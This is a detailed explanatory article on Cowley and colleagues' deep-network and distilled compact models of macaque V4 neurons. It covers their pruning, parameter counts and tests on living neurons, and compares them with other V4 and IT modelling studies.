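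| Best task-driven network, 0.45 | 0.60 ÷ 0.45 = 1.33 | 33% |

This calculation uses only the preprint's results, and the laboratory may have based its figure on updated results in the *Nature* paper. In the more demanding comparison, with ResNet50, the large model predicts another 15% of the repeatable variation in absolute terms. The comparison was also uneven by design, because all layers of the small networks were trained on the V4 recordings, but only the readouts of the task-driven models were.

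### A published score of 0.89

A score of 0.60 looks poor beside the 0.89 that Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo reported for V4 in 2019. They used features from an object-recognition network, and their score was almost twice the 0.45 that Cowley's team got from ResNet50. The recordings from the 2019 study are public. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* describes them as responses from three macaques to 640 greyscale pictures, each showing a computer-generated object, such as a car or a face, on an unrelated natural background. The monkeys saw each picture 31 to 51 times.

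Cowley and colleagues reanalysed these recordings to find out where the difference came from:

| Neurons | Readout | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bashivan's, as published | factorised | Brain-Score | 0.89 |
| Bashivan's, reanalysed | factorised | Brain-Score | 0.83 |
| Bashivan's, reanalysed | ordinary | Brain-Score | 0.73 |
| Bashivan's, reanalysed | ordinary | noise-corrected R² | 0.59 |
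| Cowley's | ordinary | noise-corrected R² | 0.41 |

The authors suspect that the difference between 0.83 and 0.89 came from a preprocessing stage in Bashivan's model that imitates the retina. Bashivan's team also used an older network, AlexNet, while the reanalysis used ResNet50. Switching from Brain-Score's metric to noise-corrected R² accounts for a further 0.14. The scores for the two laboratories' neurons still differ by 0.18 when the readout and the metric are the same.

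Cowley's use of colourful photographs does not explain the gap. In one session, the team showed 600 of their own photographs and 600 of Bashivan's pictures to the same neurons. ResNet50's mean score was 0.28 for the team's photographs and 0.32 for Bashivan's pictures, too small a difference to account for the gap.

Having ruled out other explanations, Cowley and colleagues attribute the rest to how the two teams selected neurons. Bashivan's team kept only neurons that it could find in several sessions and clearly separate from their neighbours. Cowley's team required a neuron to be present in just one session and allowed units that might mix several cells. The stricter rules used by Bashivan's team may favour neurons that are easier to predict.

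The explanation is plausible, but Cowley and colleagues do not report testing it by applying the stricter rules to their own recordings. One of those rules, the restriction to single cells, may have lowered Bashivan's score instead of raising it. In other V4 recordings, Pospisil and Bair found that a deep network predicted mixed units better than single cells, with mean noise-corrected scores of 0.57 and 0.35 respectively. If the same holds for Bashivan's data, the higher score more likely came from the requirement that a neuron remain detectable across sessions. The monkeys and the exact electrode positions also differed between the studies.

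### Predicting another laboratory's neurons

Bashivan's recordings also allowed a harder test of the large model, on animals that had contributed nothing to its training. The team fitted new readouts to Bashivan's neurons, once from the large model's features and once from ResNet50's. As a control, they did the same for their own neurons' responses to Bashivan's pictures. The median scores were:

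| Neurons | Pictures | ResNet50 | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowley's | Bashivan's | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Bashivan's | Bashivan's | 0.60 | 0.62 |

With the same pictures, the large model outscored ResNet50 by 0.18 on Cowley's neurons but by only 0.02 on Bashivan's. The gap was smaller because ResNet50 scored higher on Bashivan's neurons, while the large model's score hardly changed.

Cowley and colleagues conclude that the large model generalises to new V4 neurons but loses the advantage it gained on the neurons it was trained on. They expect it to generalise better, and to surpass ResNet50, if it is trained on more V4 neurons. The steady score of 0.62 shows that training on three monkeys did not make the model useless for other monkeys. But the model takes ResNet50's features as input, so roughly equal performance could simply mean that the extra layers preserved the useful information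 and added little for these neurons.

The lost advantage has at least two possible explanations. The small networks may have learned features specific to the neurons around three sets of electrodes. Or a weighted sum of ResNet50's features may already predict Bashivan's selected neurons well, leaving less for nonlinear layers to improve. The results don't show whether either explanation is correct. In both cases, the 33% and 50% gains apply to the neurons that Cowley's team recorded and are not yet evidence of equally large gains in predicting V4 neurons generally. This matters less for the compact models, since each one describes a neuron from the team's own recordings.

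### Other models of V4

Scores from other recent V4 studies vary even more widely:

| Model | Score | V4 result |
|---|---|---|
| Cowley and colleagues, large model | noise-corrected R², median | 0.60 |
| Pospisil and Bair, winner of a prediction contest | noise-corrected R², mean | 0.35 for single cells, 0.57 for mixed units |
| Cadena and colleagues, best task-driven model | fraction of explainable variance, mean | 0.125 |

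Much of the gap between 0.60 and 0.125 must come from differences in recordings and methods, so it does not mean that one model is almost five times better. Cowley's ResNet50 baseline scored 0.45, also far above 0.125, although Cadena's networks had the same basic architecture. Cadena and colleagues recorded single cells and showed pictures one after another with no grey gap, so the response to one picture could run into the next. Their readout used the features at only one position in the feature maps. Their score also falls when a model predicts responses that are consistently too large or too small, an error that does not affect noise-corrected R².

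Some studies report the correlation between predictions and average responses, which is a higher number than R² for the same accuracy. A correlation of 0.77 corresponds to an R² of about 0.60, and a correlation of 0.4 to only 0.16. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, combined a fixed ResNet50 with a nonlinear readout for each neuron. They kept only neurons with a correlation above 0.4, which included 98% of their V1 neurons but 52% of their V4 neurons (205 of 394). They suggest that V4 neurons have more complex preferences, and that their model lacked information about the surroundings of each picture and the pictures shown before it. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) also reports a correlation, the median over 211 V4 neurons, but for 480 pictures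 that vary in how closely they resemble pure texture.

The choice of neurons can raise a model's score. *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (2026) fits its V4 models to the 50 most reliable of 256 recording channels, which have a mean reliability of 0.90. The channels left out might have been harder to predict even after a correction for noise. Cadena and colleagues dropped 53 of their 255 V4 neurons because the picture explained less than 15% of the variation in their responses. A contest avoids these problems by giving every entrant the same neurons, pictures and score. The model that Pospisil and Bair examined won one such contest, the University of Washington V4 Neural Data Challenge, but still often failed to explain more than half of the repeatable variation.

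## Shrinking the model

Cowley and colleagues tried the simplest way to get a small model of a V4 neuron, which is to fit a small network to that neuron's recorded responses. They report in the preprint that this failed, with a median noise-corrected R² of 0.11. That was no better than the 0.13 reached using features from ResNet50 with random weights.

The cause was overfitting. The network has about 136,000 weights, and a session supplies around 2,000 pictures, or one for every 68 weights. The large model has even more weights, but it is protected because it starts from features that ResNet50 learned on other images, shares its weights across 44 sessions and averages 25 networks.

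The paper also draws on the "lottery ticket" hypothesis from machine learning. A large network contains a huge number of smaller ones, each made from a different selection of its weights. The more there are, the more likely one is to start with random values that suit the task. After training, most of the other weights are no longer needed. Researchers have removed up to 90% of a network's weights without making it less accurate.

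If this is right, a network may need to be large to learn a task but not to perform it. The compact models therefore support Cowley and colleagues' challenge to large networks, but only for the finished models, since the team needed a large one to find them. Other researchers have fitted small networks directly to V1 neurons, so starting with a large network may not always be necessary.

### Copying the large model

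Distillation gets around the shortage of recordings by training a small network to copy the outputs of a larger one. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described it in 2015 as a way to replace an ensemble of networks with a single one, and Cowley's team used it for the same purpose.

For each of the 219 test neurons, the team first fitted a readout from the large model, using half of the roughly 1,000 pictures in that neuron's session and keeping the other half for scoring. Then they ran 12 million Flickr photographs through the large model and stored its prediction of the neuron's response to each one. They trained a new small network on these pairs of photographs and predictions in a single pass, adjusting its weights to reduce the average squared difference between its output and the large model's prediction.

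The small network now had about 88 examples for every weight. The examples were also cleaner than recordings, because the large model always gives the same prediction for the same picture, so there was no trial-to-trial noise to fit.

The small network also learns the large model's mistakes. If the large model wrongly predicts a strong response to red fruit, training on 12 million photographs will only make the small network repeat that error more reliably. The small network's only link to the neuron's real responses is the readout, which the team fitted using about 500 pictures. Everything else comes from what the large model had learned from other recordings and from ResNet50.

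The small network has its own design and weights and was not cut out of the large one, although the researchers call the process compression. It works directly from the picture, without ResNet50. It has five layers of 100 filters each, a number the researchers chose after trying others.

The first layer slides five-by-five filters over the three colours of a picture 112 pixels square. The other four layers are separable, like most in the large model, but with five-by-five filters. Layers 2 and 3 move their filters two positions at a time, which reduces the maps from 112 × 112 to 28 × 28. By layer 5, each value in a map depends on a patch of the picture 49 pixels square, so the network can respond to fairly large shapes with small filters.

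The readout has a separate weight for every position in every map, unlike the large model's factorised readout, because 12 million examples are enough to fit that many weights.

### Removing filters

Counting the 100 grids of weights in the readout, the copied network has 600 filters. The authors wondered whether some neurons needed fewer than others. An edge detector, for example, might need fewer than a curve detector. They therefore pruned each network separately, in these steps:

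1. Run 5,000 random photographs through the network and record the output of every filter.
2. Starting with the readout, add up each filter's output over all positions and calculate how much this total varies from photograph to photograph.
3. Remove as many of the lowest-variance filters as possible while the rest still account for at least 90% of the variance in the layer's original output.
4. Do the same for the layer before, and continue back to layer 1.
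5. Retrain what is left on the 12 million photographs and predictions.

Here is the third step for a layer of six filters, with invented variances that add up to 100:

| Filter | Variance | Variance left after removing this filter and all weaker ones |
|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 99% |
| E | 2 | 97% |
| D | 5 | 92% |
| C | 12 | 80% |
| B | 30 | 50% |
| A | 50 | 0% |

The rule removes D, E and F and keeps A, B and C. The example assumes that the filters vary independently, so their variances add up. Filters in a real network often respond to overlapping features, so removing one of two similar filters may affect the model less than expected from its variance.

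Variance is a sensible measure because a filter whose total output is the same for every photograph does little to tell photographs apart. But a filter that responds strongly to something rare will also have a low variance over 5,000 random photographs, even if it matters a great deal when that feature appears. After such a filter is removed, retraining may let the remaining filters replace it, but if they don't, a score averaged over ordinary photographs would barely drop.

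The order of pruning also matters. A filter is useful only if later layers use its output, so once a map in layer 5 is removed, the rule can also remove the earlier filters that mainly supplied it. When the team pruned from the first layer to the last, instead of from the last to the first, about 100 more filters remained.

The preprint gives two accounts of when pruning stops. The methods section describes the single backward pass above, with its 90% threshold. According to the main text, the team stopped when prediction performance had fallen by 5% relative to the large model. Both could be true if the team chose the threshold to keep the loss near that limit. But a 5% fall from 0.60 would leave 0.57, and the compact models' median is 0.55, so the "5%" may mean five percentage points of explained variation.

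### Keeping the filters readable

Cowley's team avoided removing single weights, the more usual way to save space, because it could leave many filters with only a few scattered weights. Removing 90% of the weights evenly from the copied network would leave a typical five-by-five filter with two or three of its 25 weights. A person trying to interpret the network would still have to examine all 600 filters, and each would be harder to recognise as an edge or a curve.

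Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2021), in *Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks with Applications in Interpretability*, make the same case for pruning whole filters. By pruning and retraining, they cut one layer of the object-recognition network AlexNet from 384 filters to 214, a factor of 1.8. When they also removed single weights and stored the rest more efficiently, the layer took up 21 times less space than the original, but this did not further reduce the number of filters that someone would have to interpret.

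Cowley's team also smoothed the weights during training. After every 500,000 photographs, they blurred the readout and each filter in layers 2 to 5 with a Gaussian half a pixel wide. Each blur keeps about 62% of a weight's own value and adds about 8% of the value of each of its four nearest neighbours. The team repeated this about two dozen times over the 12 million photographs, which discourages isolated spikes in the weights. Training between blurs can restore any sharp detail that improves the predictions.

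Smoothing makes a filter easier to recognise, but the team introduced some of that smoothness, so it can't count as a discovery about V4. The team did not smooth the filters in layer 1, and they look more jagged.

### Counting the weights

The number of weights in a separable layer depends on how many maps enter it and how many leave:

weights = 25 × (maps in) + (maps in) × (maps out)

The first term is the number of weights in the five-by-five filters, one filter per incoming map, and the second is the number in the weighted sums. An unpruned layer with 100 maps in and 100 out has 2,500 + 10,000 = 12,500 weights. Layer 1 has 75 weights per filter, and the readout has 28 × 28 = 784 weights per map.

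The five layers of a pruned network might output 50, 50, 8, 8 and 6 maps. These numbers are invented, but they resemble those of the real compact models, which keep many more filters in the early layers than in the late ones.

| Part | Filters, unpruned | Weights, unpruned | Filters, illustrative pruned network | Weights, illustrative pruned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 100 | 7,500 | 50 | 3,750 |
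| Layer 2 | 100 | 12,500 | 50 | 3,750 |
| Layer 3 | 100 | 12,500 | 50 | 1,650 |
| Layer 4 | 100 | 12,500 | 8 | 264 |
| Layer 5 | 100 | 12,500 | 8 | 248 |
| Readout | 100 | 78,400 | 6 | 4,704 |
| Total | 600 | 135,900 | 172 | 14,366 |

Layer 3 has 50 filters, one for each map that comes in, although only 8 maps leave it. The counts leave out batch normalisation, which rescales each map to a standard average and spread. Including it would add a few hundred numbers to the pruned network's total.

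Pruning removes about 70% of the filters in this example but almost 90% of the weights. The readout shrinks most, from 78,400 weights to 4,704, because it has a 28-by-28 grid of weights for every map that reaches it. The weighted sums also shrink quickly, since their size depends on how many maps enter and leave a layer. Layers 4 and 5 together have only 512 weights after pruning.

Most of the total reduction happens before pruning begins. The parameter count first falls from 60 million to 135,900, a factor of about 440. Pruning then reduces it to 14,366, a further factor of 9.5, which makes the illustrative network about 4,200 times smaller than the large model. Without distillation, nearly all of that reduction would have had to come from pruning.

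### What the small models kept and lost

The 219 finished compact models have a median of 164 filters, compared with about 150,000 in the large model. The preprint gives these median scores on recorded V4 responses:

| Model | Noise-corrected R² |
|---|---|
| Large model | 0.60 |
| Compact models | 0.55 |
| ResNet50, best task-driven model | 0.45 |

Cowley and colleagues describe the compact models' accuracy as "equivalent" to the large model's in the preprint's abstract, and as "comparable" to it in the *Nature* abstract. "Comparable" is fairer, because the typical compact model loses about a twelfth of what the large model could predict and keeps two-thirds of the large model's lead over ResNet50.

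The loss seems to be spread fairly evenly. Across neurons, the scores of the large and compact models have a correlation of 0.96, so when the large model predicts a neuron well, that neuron's compact model nearly always does too. The researchers take this as a sign that no group of neurons, such as those that respond to dots, lost more accuracy than the rest. A correlation this high could still hide a few exceptions among the 219 neurons.

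The compact models also lack some of the large model's abilities that the score does not measure. The large model can predict a new neuron's responses once it has a new readout, which is how the team tested it on another laboratory's recordings. Each compact model describes only one neuron, so a new neuron requires another round of copying and pruning. A compact model is also a single network rather than an ensemble, so it cannot use differences between members' predictions to identify the photographs on which its prediction is uncertain.

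The 5,000-fold reduction in parameters applies to the model of a single neuron, not to a model of V4 as a whole. The large model shares nearly all of its weights among all the neurons it predicts, whereas each compact model predicts only one. At 12,000 parameters each, the 219 compact models together have about 2.6 million, only 23 times fewer than the large model. With 5,000 compact models, the total would equal the large model's, and V4 contains far more neurons than that. This doesn't weaken the case for studying one neuron at a time, which is what the authors wanted to do.

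### How small is small?

Public accounts of the work give several different sizes. Each one implies a number of parameters for a typical compact model:

| Account | Claim | Implied parameters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* abstract, 2026 | 60 million, reduced 5,000 times | 12,000 |
| NPR report, 2026 | 60 million, reduced to 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 2026 | about 1/1,000 of the size | 60,000 |
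| Conference poster, 2022 | 90 million, reduced 1,000 times | 90,000 |

The figures for model size in the *Nature* abstract and the NPR report agree, allowing for rounding, and the illustrative network's 14,366 weights are in the same range. Pecchia, writing for Carnegie Mellon, calls the models "thousands of times simpler", which is consistent with these figures.

If the figure from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory refers to parameters, it does not fit, and 5,000 is the number to use. It would be right for filters, since the preprint's diagram of the method shows their number falling from about 150,000 to about 150. The laboratory's figure could come from that diagram or from Cowley's 2022 poster, which gives a matching ratio.

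The preprint also reports that the compact model has about 500 times fewer parameters than ResNet50. That implies roughly 6 million parameters for ResNet50, but the complete network has about 25 million. The comparison seems to include only the layers up to the one that best predicts V4, which is appropriate because the later layers play no part in the prediction.

A compact model would easily fit in an email, as Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory claims. Networks commonly store each weight in four bytes, so the illustrative network would take up about 57 kilobytes and an unpruned network about 540 kilobytes. Many email services limit attachments to around 25 megabytes. All 219 compact models would fit within that limit, at less than 13 megabytes in total if each were the illustrative size, but the large model would need about 240 megabytes.

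Cowley's remark to NPR that one could send the model "in a tweet" is true only as a figure of speech. A standard tweet holds 280 characters, so 10,000 weights would fill 36 tweets even at one character per weight.

### Earlier compressed models of V4

Reza Abbasi-Asl and Bin Yu had already used pruning to make models of V4 easier to interpret. They presented the work at a conference in 2020 as *Interpretable modeling of neurons in cortical area V4 via compressed convolutional neural networks*. They started with AlexNet as a task-driven model and compared two ways to decide which filters to remove. One ranked filters by how much they helped AlexNet classify images, and the other by how much they helped predict the neurons' responses.

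The 2021 paper by Abbasi-Asl and Yu explains the version based on classification. For each filter in a layer, they calculate

importance = (accuracy of the whole network) − (accuracy without this filter)

Another pruning method removes the filter with the lowest importance, recalculates the importance of all the others and repeats. It measures what a filter contributes to the network's final answer, whereas Cowley's rule measures only how much the output varies within a layer. If two filters do the same job, both may look unimportant at first, but recalculating raises the importance of one after the other is removed. The repeated calculations make the method slow. Each round took about 45 minutes for AlexNet's first layer, and working through all 96 filters took 72 hours. Removing five filters per round cut this to 14 hours. Cowley's team had 219 networks to prune, with 600 filters in each,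 and ranked the filters from a single set of 5,000 photographs.

Which filters are unimportant depends on the task. Of the first 20 filters that Abbasi-Asl and Yu removed from AlexNet's first layer, 15 were selective for colour, presumably because shape matters more for naming objects. V4 neurons respond to colour, so a filter that AlexNet can classify images without may still be needed to predict a V4 neuron's responses. The results from 2020 are consistent with this. Models pruned for classification predicted V4 responses almost as well as the original, and models pruned for predicting those responses did better than the original. Removing filters can improve a model by reducing overfitting.

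Abbasi-Asl and Yu ended up with 25 AlexNet filters, which predicted the firing rates of 71 V4 neurons with an average correlation of 0.51. This figure isn't directly comparable to the compact models' 0.55, because it corresponds to an R² of only 0.26, which a correction for noise would raise by an unknown amount. The two studies also used different neurons and pictures.

The 25 filters are also not directly comparable with the 164 in a compact model, which cover the whole calculation from the picture to the response. Many of the 25 are selective for curves and textures, which suggests that they come from later layers of AlexNet and depend on the filters before them. Anyone following the full calculation would have to trace those earlier filters as well.

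Pruning alone has generally produced modest reductions when the network must stay accurate. Abbasi-Asl and Yu shrank individual AlexNet layers by factors of 1.5 to 1.8 with retraining, and classification accuracy fell from 57% to 54%. In *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models*, Fatemeh Kamali, Abbasi-Asl and colleagues pruned models that predict activity in voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a brain scanner measures. The models shrank by factors of 1.2 to 2, with accuracy within 2% of the original. Cowley's pruning step removed more, about 70% of the filters, but each of his networks had to reproduce only one neuron's responses, while AlexNet has to distinguish a thousand kinds of object.

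## Testing the small models on living neurons

The compact models' median score of 0.55 was measured on ordinary photographs. A model can do well on these without responding to the same feature as its neuron, because features in photographs tend to occur together. Suppose a neuron responds to the fine texture of leaves and its model responds to green. Most leaves are green, so the model will predict the neuron fairly well. A grey leaf or a smooth green wall would reveal the error, but a random sample contains few such pictures. It also contains few pictures that strongly activate a given neuron, so the score depends mainly on weak and moderate responses.

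Cowley and colleagues used compact models to choose or create pictures, and their preprint reports how neurons in two of the three monkeys responded. For each test, they trained the large model on earlier sessions and made a compact model for every neuron in a held-out session of ordinary photographs. They then used each compact model to find or create pictures that should raise or lower the neuron's response. In a later session, they showed the monkey these pictures along with random photographs, 250 for one monkey and 660 for the other. These compact models are not the final 219, which came from a large model also trained on the test sessions.

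| Pictures shown | Compared with | Mean change in response | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 500,000 photographs | random photographs | +137.3% | 9.2 |
| Images synthesised from noise | random photographs | +152.8% | 10.8 |
| Photographs altered to raise the response | the same photographs, unaltered | +83.6% | 5.9 |
| Photographs altered to lower the response | the same photographs, unaltered | −33.2% | 2.5 |
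| Best photographs, smoothed where the model indicates | the same photographs, unsmoothed | −46.1% | 3.5 |
| Best photographs, smoothed in random places | the same photographs, unsmoothed | −3.7% | 1.9 |

Each figure is the average of the percentage changes in individual neurons, so neurons that normally fire little can have a large effect on it. If one neuron goes from 5 to 15 spikes per second (a 200% increase) and another from 40 to 60 (50%), the average increase is 125%, but their combined firing rises by only 67%.

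The researchers call these causal tests because they change the picture and measure how the neuron responds. The tests can show which visual features drive a neuron, but not whether the brain computes the response by the same steps as the model.

### Pairing a neuron with a model

The original neuron may be gone by the day of the test, so the team paired each neuron recorded that day with the compact model that best predicted its responses to the other pictures. If three models scored 0.12, 0.48 and 0.30 for a neuron, the team would pair it with the second and examine its responses to the pictures made from that model.

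If the neuron recorded that day fires strongly to the pictures, the model has correctly predicted a preference in a living V4 neuron, whether or not it is the neuron the model was based on. Testing a model on the wrong neuron would usually weaken the effect, because the pictures would suit a different cell, so the figures in the table may understate how well a model predicts its own neuron.

Pairing each neuron with the best-fitting model available also makes the test easier in one respect. If a neuron is still present but its own model is bad, a better model of a similar cell can replace it. The results cover only the models that fitted some neuron best, and the rest were not tested.

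The preprint compares each neuron's responses to its preferred images with its responses to random photographs, but not with its responses to other neurons' preferred images, which the monkey saw in the same session. That second comparison would show how much of the increased response is specific to the neuron, since a picture with strong edges and vivid colours might drive many V4 neurons harder than an average photograph does.

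### Finding and synthesising preferred images

The team ran 500,000 random photographs through each compact model and selected those with the highest predicted response. One monkey saw the best photograph for each model and the other saw ten. Across 78 neurons, responses to the selected photographs were about 2.4 times as strong as the average response to a random photograph. That average is a modest standard, since some of the random photographs will also have driven a neuron well above it.

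A search can only find pictures that someone has taken. The team therefore also synthesised images by gradient ascent, which adjusts a picture step by step to raise the model's output. A picture of 112 by 112 pixels in three colours has 37,632 values. The gradient gives the rate at which the output would change as each of them increased, and each step moves all the values accordingly:

next picture = current picture + η × ∇f(current picture)

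Here f is the model's predicted response, ∇f its gradient and η the step size, which the team set to 10. Suppose a picture has only two values, x₁ and x₂, and a model computes 0.5x₁ − 0.2x₂. The gradient is (0.5, −0.2), so one step adds 5 to x₁ and subtracts 2 from x₂, which raises the predicted response by 2.9. In a compact model the gradient changes with the picture, because the ReLUs switch on and off, so the procedure has to recalculate it after every step.

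The team started from random noise and followed the gradient for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the output no longer changed. This can produce very unnatural images, so they blurred the gradient at every step and the image every 50 steps. The finished images contained edges, curves, dots and textures, as earlier studies of V4 would suggest. The neurons responded to them about 2.5 times as strongly as they did, on average, to random photographs.

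Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) had already used an object-recognition network to synthesise images that pushed V4 sites beyond their naturally occurring firing levels. MIT News reported the result as a sign that such models resemble the brain closely enough to control brain states in animals. The Harvard Gazette's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’* (2026) describes how Binxu Wang and Carlos Ponce steer an image generator without a predictive model, using the responses of the recorded neurons themselves.

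### Small changes to a photograph

Preferred images push a neuron outside its usual working range. To test the models under conditions closer to ordinary vision, Cowley's team made two slightly altered versions of a photograph, one to raise the model's output and one to lower it. They call the results adversarial images, a machine-learning term for pictures with small alterations that greatly change a network's output. The team made 10 or 12 such photographs with each model, depending on the monkey.

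Cowley's team also altered photographs by following the gradient, upwards or downwards. They stopped after 50 steps or once the colour values had moved by an average of more than 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 4%. Machine-learning researchers usually set a lower limit so that people will not notice the changes, but Cowley's team wanted the monkey to be able to see them. They were testing whether a model could pick out an effective change from the practically endless small changes one could make to a photograph.

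The models succeeded in both directions, with the upward versions raising the response by 84% on average and the downward versions lowering it by 33%. These percentages exaggerate the difference between the two effects, because a firing rate cannot fall by more than 100% but has no such limit on how far it can rise. An 84% rise multiplies the rate by 1.84, and a 33% fall divides it by about 1.5.

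This test is more informative than the one with preferred images because the two versions had opposite effects. Both were made from the same photograph, with the same limit on how much it could be changed. If V4 neurons fired more whenever a photograph looked altered, both versions would have raised the response.

### Smoothing what the model relies on

A compact model can also predict which parts of a photograph matter to a neuron. The team smoothed one small patch of a photograph, ran the altered image through the model and noted how much the output changed. They repeated this across the photograph to map the effect of each patch. For one model and a photograph of a squirrel, smoothing the eyes lowered the predicted response most, while smoothing the fur or the edges around the left eye raised it.

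To check such maps, the team took each model's preferred photographs and used the model to choose 25 separate patches in each one where smoothing would change the response most. Recording time was too limited to test many more. They then showed the monkey 25 versions of each photograph, each with one patch smoothed. The preprint reports that the neurons' responses largely matched the predicted maps, but it supports this with examples and gives no overall score.

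In a further experiment, the team took a model's preferred photograph and smoothed the patch where smoothing would lower the model's output most. They then chose the next patch in the same way, without letting patches overlap. As a control, they smoothed the same number of pixels in random places. Smoothing the chosen patches cut the neurons' responses by 46%, while smoothing the random ones cut them by 4%.

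This is good evidence that the models locate the features a neuron uses. However, the control matches the area smoothed but not the amount of detail removed. Random patches will sometimes land on clear sky, where smoothing hardly changes the photograph. Part of the difference between 46% and 4% could therefore arise because the models pick patches with more detail. A control that removed equal amounts of detail would be a stricter test.

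### Right about direction, wrong about size

The compact models badly overestimated how much more strongly the neurons would respond to synthesised images than to the best photographs. They predicted an average of 111.7 more spikes per second for the synthesised images, but in the recordings the two kinds of image drove the neurons about equally, with no statistically significant difference (p = 0.836). The table's figures of 153% and 137% are therefore not evidence that synthesis found better images than the search did.

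The preprint measures this failure with a different kind of R² from the one used to score the models:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences from the mean response)

Each neuron contributes one response, averaged over its images. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predicting the overall mean for every neuron, and negative for anything worse. For the synthesised images R² was −26, which means that the squared errors added up to 27 times the variation among the neurons, and the typical error was about five times the spread of the responses. For the best photographs R² was 0.2. Neither figure includes a correction for noise.

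A score of −26 does not mean that the predictions were unrelated to the responses. Suppose three neurons fire 40, 60 and 80 spikes per second, and their models predict 125, 145 and 165:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 40 | 60 | 80 | |
| Prediction | 125 | 145 | 165 | |
| Prediction error | 85 | 85 | 85 | 21,675 |
| Difference from the mean response | −20 | 0 | 20 | 800 |

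Here R² is 1 − 21,675/800, or about −26. The squared correlation is still 1, because the predicted differences between neurons are correct. Noise-corrected R² is also a squared correlation, so an error of this kind would not lower it.

The models correctly predicted that one image would excite a neuron more than an average photograph, that one alteration would raise its response and another would lower it, and that some patches mattered more than others. This makes them good enough for learning what a neuron prefers or for finding a picture to excite or suppress it, but not for replacing the neuron and predicting its firing rates for unfamiliar images. The researchers conclude that the models capture their neurons' preferences even for images far outside the training photographs. The tests support this conclusion for the direction of the effects but not for their size.

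Even for the best photographs, 0.2 is a low score. Some of the error may come from how the neurons were paired, because noise-corrected R² ignores scale, so a neuron that fires at half the rate of the one originally modelled can still be an excellent match. But this would affect both kinds of image, so it cannot explain why the photographs scored 0.2 and the synthesised images −26.

Cowley and colleagues give an explanation that can account for this. Gradient ascent used every weight in the model and could adjust every pixel, so it tailored each image to that particular model. It could raise the model's output either by adding what the neuron prefers or by exploiting a mistake in the model, and it did not distinguish between the two. A search through photographs has much less freedom to exploit mistakes. The synthesised images also lay well outside the range of the training pictures, where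 no data had corrected the model. The models' design may have contributed too, because a ReLU's output has no upper limit, whereas a real neuron has a maximum firing rate.

The researchers suggest training on images from outside the normal range. They had already begun to do this with the large model, which learned from gaudy images and from photographs on which its members disagreed. The compact models, however, copy the large model's predictions for 12 million ordinary photographs, so they have little opportunity to learn what it predicts for stranger images. Synthesised images would be easy to add to that copying stage, but they would help only if the large model correctly predicted how neurons respond to them.

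### Comparing models by how well they control neurons

Cowley's tests compare a model's images with ordinary or unaltered photographs, never with images made from a rival model, so they don't show whether the compact models identify a neuron's preferences better or worse than the large model or ResNet50.

A group at Harvard University has developed a way to make such comparisons. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (29 October 2026) notes that hundreds of different models predict the responses of visual neurons equally well. The researchers used leading models to make series of images, each series designed to move a neuron through 11 firing rates, some within its normal range and some far beyond it. When they showed the images to monkeys, models that had seemed equally good at prediction differed in how precisely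 they could control the neurons.

Wang (2025), an earlier abstract from the same project in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes recordings from five macaques in V4, the neighbouring area V3 and the front part of IT. The monkeys first saw about 1,000 photographs. Overnight, the team fitted weighted sums of features from ten ready-made networks to the responses. They then used each model to alter ten photographs towards 11 target response levels, and showed the results to the monkeys in a second session. Apart from AlexNet, most of the models had predicted responses to held-out photographs about equally well. Networks with adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, gave the best control over responses. For some recording channels, the correlation between intended and actual responses exceeded 0.8.

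The difference is clearest in a smaller study with just two models. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compared a standard ResNet50 with an adversarially trained version. They recorded from regions of IT that respond to faces, and fitted both models to responses to 800 photographs. At many sites the two scored almost identically on new photographs. The team then made images for five reliable sites in each monkey and measured how closely the responses followed the intended levels:

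| | Standard ResNet50 | Adversarially trained ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey, mean correlation | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Second monkey, mean correlation | 0.31 | 0.71 |

The adversarially trained model's images emphasised the outlines of faces, while the standard model's relied more on local textures such as hair and fur. According to *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, the monkey saw the images the day after the team made them, under identical recording conditions. The researchers also made images for which one model predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Only the adversarially trained model's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' responses.

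*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can predict brain responses well but control them poorly. Some features, such as very fine detail, vary little across natural photographs. A model can give such a feature the wrong weight without losing much accuracy, but image synthesis follows the weights, so it will change that feature a great deal.

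An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a neuron's response equals feature A, which has a standard deviation of 10 across photographs. A model computes A + 3B, where B is a fine-detail feature that does not affect the neuron and has a standard deviation of only 0.1. If A and B vary independently, the model still explains 99.9% of the variation in the responses. But gradient ascent on the model adds 3 units of B for every unit of A, so the predicted response rises by 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 while the real response rises by 1.

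This matches what happened to the compact models, which predicted neurons' responses to ordinary photographs reasonably well but greatly overestimated their responses to synthesised images. The theory deals with weighted sums, so it applies only by analogy to a compact model, which has several nonlinear layers. Wang and colleagues also report that some models fail to control neurons but can still predict which of another model's images will work. A compact model might likewise be more reliable for choosing images than for making them.

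The adversarial training results give some support to the remedy Cowley's team proposed, which also involves training on unusual images. But the networks in the Harvard experiments had learned to recognise objects in those images, while Cowley's compact models would have to learn how a neuron responds to them.

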